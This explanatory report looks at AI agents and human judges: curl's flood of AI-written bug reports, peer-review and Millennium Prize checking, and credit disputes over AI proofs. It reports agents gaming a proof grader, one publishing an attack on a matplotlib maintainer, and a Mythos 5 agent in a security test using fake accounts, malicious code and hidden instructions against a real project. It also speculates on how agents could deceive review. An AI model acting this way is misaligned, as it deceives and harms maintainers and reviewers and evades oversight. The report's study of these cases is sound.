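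Language models made it easy to produce reports that looked serious. In December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, in good English and with a suggested fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the flaw and spent part of the day asking questions before he closed the report. He suspected that an LLM had written the replies. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes another report whose faulty function, crash and debugging session were all fictitious. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

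The project tried several remedies. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

Submissions fell sharply at first, then returned in larger numbers. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the preceding months involved AI, and they were typically accurate but far too long. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts.

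It isn't clear how much ending the bounty helped, because AI tools improved over the same months and people kept sending reports without the prospect of payment. They could still earn credit, since finding a vulnerability in such widely used software impresses other researchers. This may also be why reports tend to exaggerate. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a batch of 45 findings from an AI scanner. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining one recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

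By the time of *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. During one stretch in October there were about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took four hours, ten reports would occupy five people for a full working day, every day. The maintainers took three further steps:

- They refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.
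- From 26 October they moved reports of low and medium severity into public view, so that more people could help.
- They limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that handling reports of minor flaws in public will give attackers slightly longer to exploit them before users get the fix. The curl project can't simply dismiss these flaws, because if it refuses to list a real vulnerability in the CVE system, the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

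### Deceiving a judge and swamping one

Submissions can overload a judge without deceiving her. She may be right about everything she has read but not have time to read the rest. In 2025, invented bug reports deceived curl's maintainers only briefly but took up a lot of their time. In 2026 most reports were accurate, and the maintainers were more overloaded than before. Few of the senders can have intended this. Each may have wanted only to get one report confirmed, and the overload came from the number of reports.

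Better detection protects a judge from deception, but it can make swamping worse, because each submission then takes longer to check. Swamping can in turn make deception easier if the judge starts to skim. Liu and colleagues model this feedback with two groups. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted rather than to discover something, and y the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. The advantage of each shortcut over the careful alternative is

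- for authors: α + βy
- for reviewers: γ + κx

where α and γ are the advantages when everyone else is careful, and β and κ measure how much the other group's shortcuts add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = −0.2, γ = −0.3 and β = κ = 0.5. Writing for acceptance then pays once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and superficial reviewing pays once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. A field that starts below both thresholds moves towards careful work. One that starts above both moves towards shortcuts and stays there, because nobody gains by being careful alone. A temporary flood of submissions could therefore do lasting damage.

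Liu and colleagues present this as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference, and their own numbers are illustrative too. Real judges also have options that the model leaves out. Curl's maintainers, for example, closed for a month and then changed the rules, rather than skimming the reports or continuing to work through an endless queue.

### The arithmetic of repeated submission

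An agent that can't fool a reviewer reliably might still succeed by trying often. If a reviewer wrongly accepts an unsound paper with probability p, the chance of at least one acceptance in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, an agent that submits 20 independent papers has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. A useless method has the same chance of looking effective at least once in 20 experiments tested at the 5% significance level. The agent would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance and 59 for a 95% chance. At the $9 per paper that Zhang and colleagues paid, 20 papers would cost $180. With the LLM judges in *BadScientist*, the least successful strategy had a 32% chance per paper, so at least one acceptance in 20 independent attempts would be almost certain.

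In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. A 5% error rate could mean that every unsound paper has a 5% chance of passing each reviewer, or that one unsound paper in 20 passes every reviewer and the rest pass none. In the second case, sending the same paper to 20 reviewers would succeed only 5% of the time, while sending 20 different papers would still give a 64% chance that at least one passes. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that human review lies between these two cases, since a new committee changed many decisions but kept most of them. LLM judges may be closer to the second case if many reviewers use the same model, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

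A paper also usually needs more than one favourable reviewer. If it needed three, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. For 20 such papers, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 0.25%. Reviewers who rely on the same signs of quality don't make mistakes independently, so the real figure would be higher.

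Getting caught can end the series early. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of acceptance and a probability c that the judge recognises the fraud and bans the author for good. Otherwise the paper gets an ordinary rejection and the author can try again. The chance of an acceptance within 20 attempts is then

P = 0.05 × (1 − r²⁰) / (1 − r), where r = 0.95 − c.

This comes to about 17% with c = 25%, but only about 6% with c = 75%, the share of fabricated papers that reviewers catch in the simulation in *When Reviews Gate Access*. That simulation bars authors for two review cycles, which would leave them more chances than a permanent ban. A ban also works only if the judge can recognise the author next time, and an agent could open new accounts, as curl's banned users could.

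p also doesn't stay at 5%, since agents learn from rejections and reviewers tire or grow suspicious. Journals generally forbid authors to submit the same paper to more than one journal at once, so 20 rounds of review could take years, though an agent could submit 20 different papers at the same time. A funder with a fixed budget can't make more awards when it gets more applications, so if every applicant uses an agent, the extra attempts largely cancel out.

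How much an agent gains from one wrongful acceptance also depends on where it happens. While curl still paid bug bounties, getting one false report accepted would have been enough to collect a bounty. Getting a flawed proof accepted would only start the Millennium Prize's waiting period of at least two years, during which other mathematicians could look for the error.

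## Prize committees and the checking of proofs

An agent told to win a Millennium Prize would face a slower and more cautious judge than a conference or a bug bounty. No agent is known to have manipulated a prize committee, so we have to estimate the risk from the prize's rules and how agents have behaved in smaller contests.

### From publication to award

According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's web page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the current rules date from September 2018, and the institute gives applicants no other guidance. The institute makes most of the important decisions at its "sole discretion".

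The agent must first publish its proof in a qualifying journal. The journal must have named editors whom people can contact, a board member who knows the field well enough to find a suitable referee, a published refereeing process, and a listing in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. The Clay Mathematics Institute keeps no list of approved journals, so an agent that picks a lenient one may learn years later that the journal doesn't qualify. During refereeing, the agent can try to influence the referees, for instance by hiding a gap in the proof. The referees and the editor are the people most likely to notice this. The institute may relax its conditions on the journal if experts advise that the published solution is probably correct, but it picks those experts itself.

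At least two years of scrutiny follow. When an agent sends out many papers, each extra attempt improves its chances, but here each extra reader makes them worse. Suppose n specialists read the proof independently and each has a chance d of finding a hidden gap. The gap survives with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d is 10%, the chance that every reader misses the gap is 1.5% with 40 readers and 73% with three. The rules describe a plausible solution as "effectively unmissable", so many people would probably start reading. An agent could still write a proof so long and unpleasant that few finish it. It could also harass a mathematician who reports an error, but she would know and could tell her colleagues.

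The institute then decides whether mathematicians generally accept the proof. This is probably the easiest step to game, because publications about the proof count as evidence and an agent can easily produce papers under other names. But the rules refer to "independent researchers", so the institute would have grounds to discount support from people nobody had met. Awards are a subtler problem, because if an agent fooled one prize committee, both the institute and the next committee could count that award as evidence. Direct lobbying would achieve little, since no body affiliated with the institute accepts requests to recognise a solution.

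If the institute decides to consider the proof in detail, it appoints an advisory committee. Deliberations stay confidential for 50 years unless the institute's governing bodies agree to release them earlier, and candidates get no explanation of the decision. The secrecy makes it hard for an agent to find out whom to flatter or threaten, and without feedback it can't refine its approach. But the secrecy also means that outsiders would have little chance of finding out if an agent did influence a committee member. The committee's report doesn't bind the institute, which can investigate further, so influencing one member might not be enough.

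Finally, the institute decides who gets the money. It pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it can mention the people who published them in the prize citation or recommend that they share the award. An agent could leave their work out of its bibliography, but those people would probably notice. If the institute can't decide whether a proof is correct or who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. It can reconsider a refusal two years after new information comes to light, but the rules contain no procedure for taking a prize back, so it has good reason to decide slowly.

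### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof removes most of the worry about hidden gaps. In Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first, and it rejects a step whose only justification is that experts consider it standard. Unless the kernel has a bug, any proof it accepts is valid.

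Lean's kernel checks the statement that the author wrote, which may not be the one that people have in mind. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so if someone formalises the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to exclude 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. An agent could "refute" the theorem in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. If the formal statement instead includes an impossible assumption, anything follows from it, so the agent could prove the theorem just as easily.

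As Quanta Magazine points out, people must still check that the formal statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes an expert. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the definitions have to capture what counts as a smooth force and a finite energy. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's own models, formalised and verified the proof in 17 hours. The kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the file, but someone outside the company should read the formal statement.

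A Lean file also can't show whose idea the proof was or whether the result matters. The Clay Mathematics Institute said of the Riemann hypothesis, which already has a formally verified proof, that the journey to rigorous human understanding "will undoubtedly be arduous".

### One hundred agents and a flawed checker

A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 shows what can happen when only a program checks that a formal statement is the right one. The researchers gave 71 conjectures written in Lean to 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and hadn't set out to study cheating.

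The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a set-up in which the agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, to which the platform added every proof that passed the grader. The first agent to submit an accepted proof closed that problem for everyone else. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit, but only the grader enforced the ban.

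In just under an hour the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent that was stuck found a flaw in the grader. The agent could change what the symbols in a theorem meant, turning an open conjecture into something trivially true, without altering the text that the grader compared with the original. Other agents found the false proofs in the library, worked out the method and copied it. Within half an hour the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. They were giving Lean valid proofs of altered statements, so the trick didn't depend on a logical error in Lean. The fault was in the grader around it, which was supposed to catch the alterations.

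| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Dismissed the rules and cheated | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Noticed the cheating and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

So 14 agents were enough to use up the problems that the other 86 might have worked on honestly. One agent that switched to cheating reasoned that the threat in the instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. Another saw the supply of problems shrinking and decided to cheat faster. The library probably made things worse, since the grader had approved every false proof in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that, in other groups of agents, the same cheat spread less when it was labelled "rejected".

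The 24% of agents that objected did so without being asked. One audited the library and warned three others that "there is no math" in the proofs. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers take away the cheaters' credit. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over. One agent guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test its alignment, so some agents may have behaved well because they thought they were being watched.

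The cheating recurred in independent runs, so it was not a fluke. But the agents exploited a program and didn't have to persuade a person. A mathematician who read one of the files closely could have seen that the symbols had new meanings. The danger is that a prize committee might see that a checker had accepted the proof and not read the file. The Clay rules remove one pressure in this experiment, because two years of scrutiny give an honest competitor time to challenge a false claim.

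### Thirty referees and ten problems

In June 2026, 30 mathematicians refereed AI proofs under unusually good conditions. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. The contributors had solved each problem in at most eight pages but had not published the solutions. They agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems unless the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies during the project. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, several leading models solved none of the ten.

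The organisers then ran four systems themselves, so that nobody could help the AI. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams had built the other three, programs that call publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and could look things up online. Together they produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault.

The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three experts in its field. Referees chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. If they were unsure whether an error was minor, they had to ask themselves whether they would trust a competent specialist's fix without checking it.

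For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, a question in metric geometry. The figure of seven combines the results of four systems, so it may overstate what any one of them could do. It also predates the much stronger models of the autumn. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

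The referees also found that the AI solutions tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and skip over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The systems may have been unable to do the hard steps, and nothing in the study suggests a plan to deceive. But a tired referee could miss such a gap as easily as one that an agent had hidden on purpose. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that checking AI proofs takes a lot of effort and that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way".

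Another problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled a famous question about paper Möbius bands. He posed a variant that no one could answer by simply quoting his paper, and said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Several solutions copied his labels and his phrasing, in places line by line, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. Yet under their grading rules, bad citations could not push a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", even if it misled readers about whose idea it was.

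These referees were probably better placed than most to catch errors. They met in person, could ask one another mathematical questions, and each had at most four solutions to read, none longer than 12 pages. A journal that receives a very long AI proof would struggle to match those conditions.

### Did OpenAI prove what the prize asks for?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which might look like the kind of loophole that an agent would exploit. The equations are

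∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, which is greater than zero, and f an outside force such as gravity. The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
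|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endless | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Endless | Smooth, and fading with distance and time | Some start and some force allow no smooth flow that lasts forever |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth, and fading with time | The same |

A and B also cover only starting flows that meet certain conditions, such as dying away at great distances in A. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, so the proof satisfies the problem as written. Under the prize rules, a solution in either direction gets the standard evaluation. For most of the other problems, the institute may pay only a small prize for a counterexample if the problem remains open once mathematicians reword it or exclude a special case. That clause doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, although the institute can still decide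 that a solution fails to answer the official question satisfactorily.

It is less clear whether the proof meets the spirit of the problem, because C is not the exact opposite of A. If an unforced fluid could break down, C would be true, because C allows a force of zero. But fluids might break down only under certain forces, in which case A and C would both be true. One team could then prove A and another C, and both would have solved the official problem. The September proof therefore did not settle whether an unforced fluid can break down.

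Fefferman evidently didn't regard the forced version as a trick. He offered the four statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while "retaining the heart of the problem", and he told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" by the solution. The force has to be smooth, so a solver can't push the fluid infinitely hard. According to OpenAI, the fluid starts at rest, and as it speeds up, enormous terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them remains smooth. Earlier researchers had produced breakdowns with rougher forces, which didn't qualify.

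OpenAI gave all four statements to different groups of agents, so the agents did not quietly choose an easier question. The problem's author deliberately offered the option of including a force, and OpenAI's announcement mentions the force, so using that option did not manipulate anyone.

About ten weeks later, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI heavily, released a proof that the fluid can break down with no outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed that day's results by how well mathematicians had digested them. A related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, came first because it already had a proof that people could read. The unforced Navier–Stokes result answers the harder question, so the Clay Mathematics Institute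 may eventually have to compare two solutions. It has not yet committed itself to either. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's proof, the institute said only that the problem had "apparently been settled".

### Disputes over credit

In August 2026, mathematicians objected to ten results that OpenAI had just released. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. One concerned how tightly balls can fit into a box in 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised its key argument from a paper he and a collaborator published in 2016, and he believes the omission "points to research misconduct". The other result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019,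 although OpenAI had said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade.

OpenAI changed the press release, said it took responsibility for the results' correctness, and promised small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, another critic, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blames the company's publicity staff for exaggerating.

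The Navier–Stokes dispute is more bitter. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They announced their results, including a breakdown for the forced Euler equations, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work and benefited from it. The Next Web reports that he also described comments he took as threats to his career and an attempt to exclude Alpöge because of his employer.

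OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody looked up specific users' data to solve the problem. In its announcement, the company said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. It also said that the proofs differ significantly, and recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. OpenAI disputes Buckmaster's description of their private conversations, and The Next Web found no independent account of them.

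Both teams built on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The remaining gap was that their combined force was not smooth enough for the prize. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. Under the Clay rules, they could share in an award even though they did not finish the proof.

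These accusations all concern how companies and their staff behaved. Nobody alleges that an agent deceived a referee or approached a committee. The missing citations still matter for the running example, because a proof that omits its sources looks more original than it is, whether or not the agent meant to take the credit. Miller could complain because he recognised his own argument. If the person whose idea was borrowed had died or left the field, a committee might never learn of the omission.

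### Famous problems as benchmarks

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against AI companies' "push" to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) posted it under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems and did not object to prizes as such, but they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing, simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI companies will mass-produce true-or-false answers and rush to announce them before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work.

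This is Goodhart's law applied to mathematics, and it doesn't require a dishonest agent. Even a correct proof could defeat the purpose of the prize, if that purpose is understanding and nobody learns anything from the proof. Tao (2026) had made a similar point about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers and scientists already know well what their fluid simulations can and can't do. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

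More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If it takes a community of mathematicians to interpret an AI proof, Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

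The readable proof for the Euler equations gives some support to Nguyen's view. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof from his earlier work on fluids "the most horrendous I have ever read", but by November he and his colleagues had produced one on a related problem that people could follow. They chose to do that extra work, and other mathematicians may not do it for a company's proof. Buckmaster described one of the papers he released in September, under pressure to publish quickly, as "AI slop".

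OpenAI's account fits the medallists' description of a benchmark. The company set out to evaluate a new model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and published the result partly to tell the world how fast AI is progressing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, less than Daily Baltic's estimate but more than the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute can withhold its $1 million until people understand the proof, but OpenAI got worldwide attention on the day of the announcement.

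## Software maintainers pressured by AI agents

The reports that swamped curl took up a lot of its maintainers' time, but they were about the code. In 2026, two agents targeted the people who judge code. In February, one published an attack on a maintainer who had refused its change. In July, the other submitted malicious code to a small project and invented people to help get it approved.

### A refused change to matplotlib

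Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library slightly faster, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for refusing the code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, because reviewing them takes up volunteers' time. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

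The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media reports that the post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". That complaint was partly accurate, and contributors are free to criticise a project's rules in public. But the agent had also researched Shambaugh personally, and he says its posts contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else.

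The post didn't get the code merged, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog, though he didn't survey the discussion systematically. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that it later admitted an AI tool had made up.

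### What the operator did

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a social experiment. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

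The agent's main task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the changes. The operator also told it to blog about its work. The operator says they usually answered the agent's messages in five to ten words, typically "you respond, dont ask me" when it mentioned a comment on one of its submissions. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for at least six days after the attack.

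OpenClaw agents also read a personality file that both the operator and the agent can edit. In this case, the file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, and described everything else as "fair game". Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI text. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared, so the agent may have written it.

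Shambaugh considers three explanations:

| Explanation | His estimate | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack on its own | 75% | It produced the research and long posts faster than a person could, during 59 hours of continuous activity, and later apologised |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and may have invented the personality file |
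| A person wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people had posed as AI agents elsewhere |

These are guesses by Shambaugh, whom the agent attacked, although he also gives the evidence against his preferred explanation. Even if he is right, the operator contributed to the attack by giving the agent a combative personality and almost no supervision. Shambaugh notes that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

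It is harder to tell what the agent was trying to achieve. Researchers at Anthropic describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The agent did link to it in the discussion of the refused change, where he was sure to see it. But an agent that was retaliating, or playing the stubborn character described in its file, would have behaved in much the same way. An agent set on getting its code merged would probably have kept up the pressure, whereas this one apologised. The case shows that an agent can damage the reputation of someone who judges its work with little effort, but it is weak evidence that this agent was pursuing a favourable verdict.

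### Invented supporters for malicious code

The July incident began as a test of agents' hacking ability at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet.

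| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 actions were not independent. Most came from a single agent's sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and later agents found and used them. We therefore can't infer from the rate of 9 in 43 how often a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would start behaving this way.

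The institute had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Members of the public can also give agents internet access, but AISI says the combination of open internet access and disabled filters doesn't reflect how developers release their most advanced models. The agents did not break out of their test environment. No one had told them to deceive people or told them not to.

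In the most serious run, an agent based on Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found myNetwork, a real project with no connection to it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the developer's software would give it a way into its target.

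The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and proposed a change that was supposed to fix a crash but contained malicious code. It also sent emails under false names to the maintainer and another developer and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer in public. The agent edited the code to make it look harmless, argued with Demir and kept asking for approval. It then used a second invented account to vouch for the change. An excerpt from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows that the agent timed this comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent used its first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

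Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with help from a Claude model, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons.

Unlike the matplotlib agent, which attacked Shambaugh openly, this one relied on the maintainer not knowing who was speaking. It used a second account to invent a supporter, which is clearly manipulation. An agent with a flawed proof could do the same to a mathematician who had found the gap. She might also start to doubt herself if several apparent colleagues said they had checked the argument and found nothing wrong.

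AISI learned of the attack on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says the agents came close to succeeding in several cases and failed because people were vigilant. It also warns that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In August it was still unsure when the agent had realised it was dealing with real people.

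### Replaying the attack

In October AISI published a follow-up investigation of that uncertainty, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. When a task gets too long for a model's working memory, software summarises the earlier part and the model continues from the summary. The researchers created such a summary, edited it and let the model continue. Another language model simulated the websites and people the agent dealt with, so nothing reached the real internet.

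The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

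With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. Most of the attacks stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays. These counts include replays in which the model only prepared an attack. The researchers put the prohibition in the model's summary of its own work; a model might give it more weight in the operator's instructions.

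The researchers then looked at how Mythos 5 justified its belief that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the project's file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have put the maintainer there. This follows only if attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although the date was correct.

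Every invalid argument Mythos 5 made favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 used more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As Mythos 5 continued the attack, it became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this.

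The researchers also placed eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
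| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, so these rates describe agents that were already stuck. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

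The newest Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. These experiments can't show how the newest models behave when they don't suspect a test, which a maintainer would need to know.

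### Four explanations for the July attack

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that everyone was part of the exercise, as it called the people it targeted "personas". But if a factual mistake had caused the attack, 16 corrections should have made some difference. Perhaps the model lost track of the corrections while it worked, even though it could use them to answer a direct question. The replays were also in fact simulations, so a model that recognized this would have been right to think that nobody was in danger. That objection applies only weakly to Mythos 5, which rarely said that its results were fabricated in the larger set of exercises.

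A second explanation is that the task seemed impossible. In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one, and they wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the rules. Cheating is most tempting in that situation. But AISI reports that agents with the right instructions also took unsanctioned action in other runs, so the wrong prompt can't be the whole explanation.

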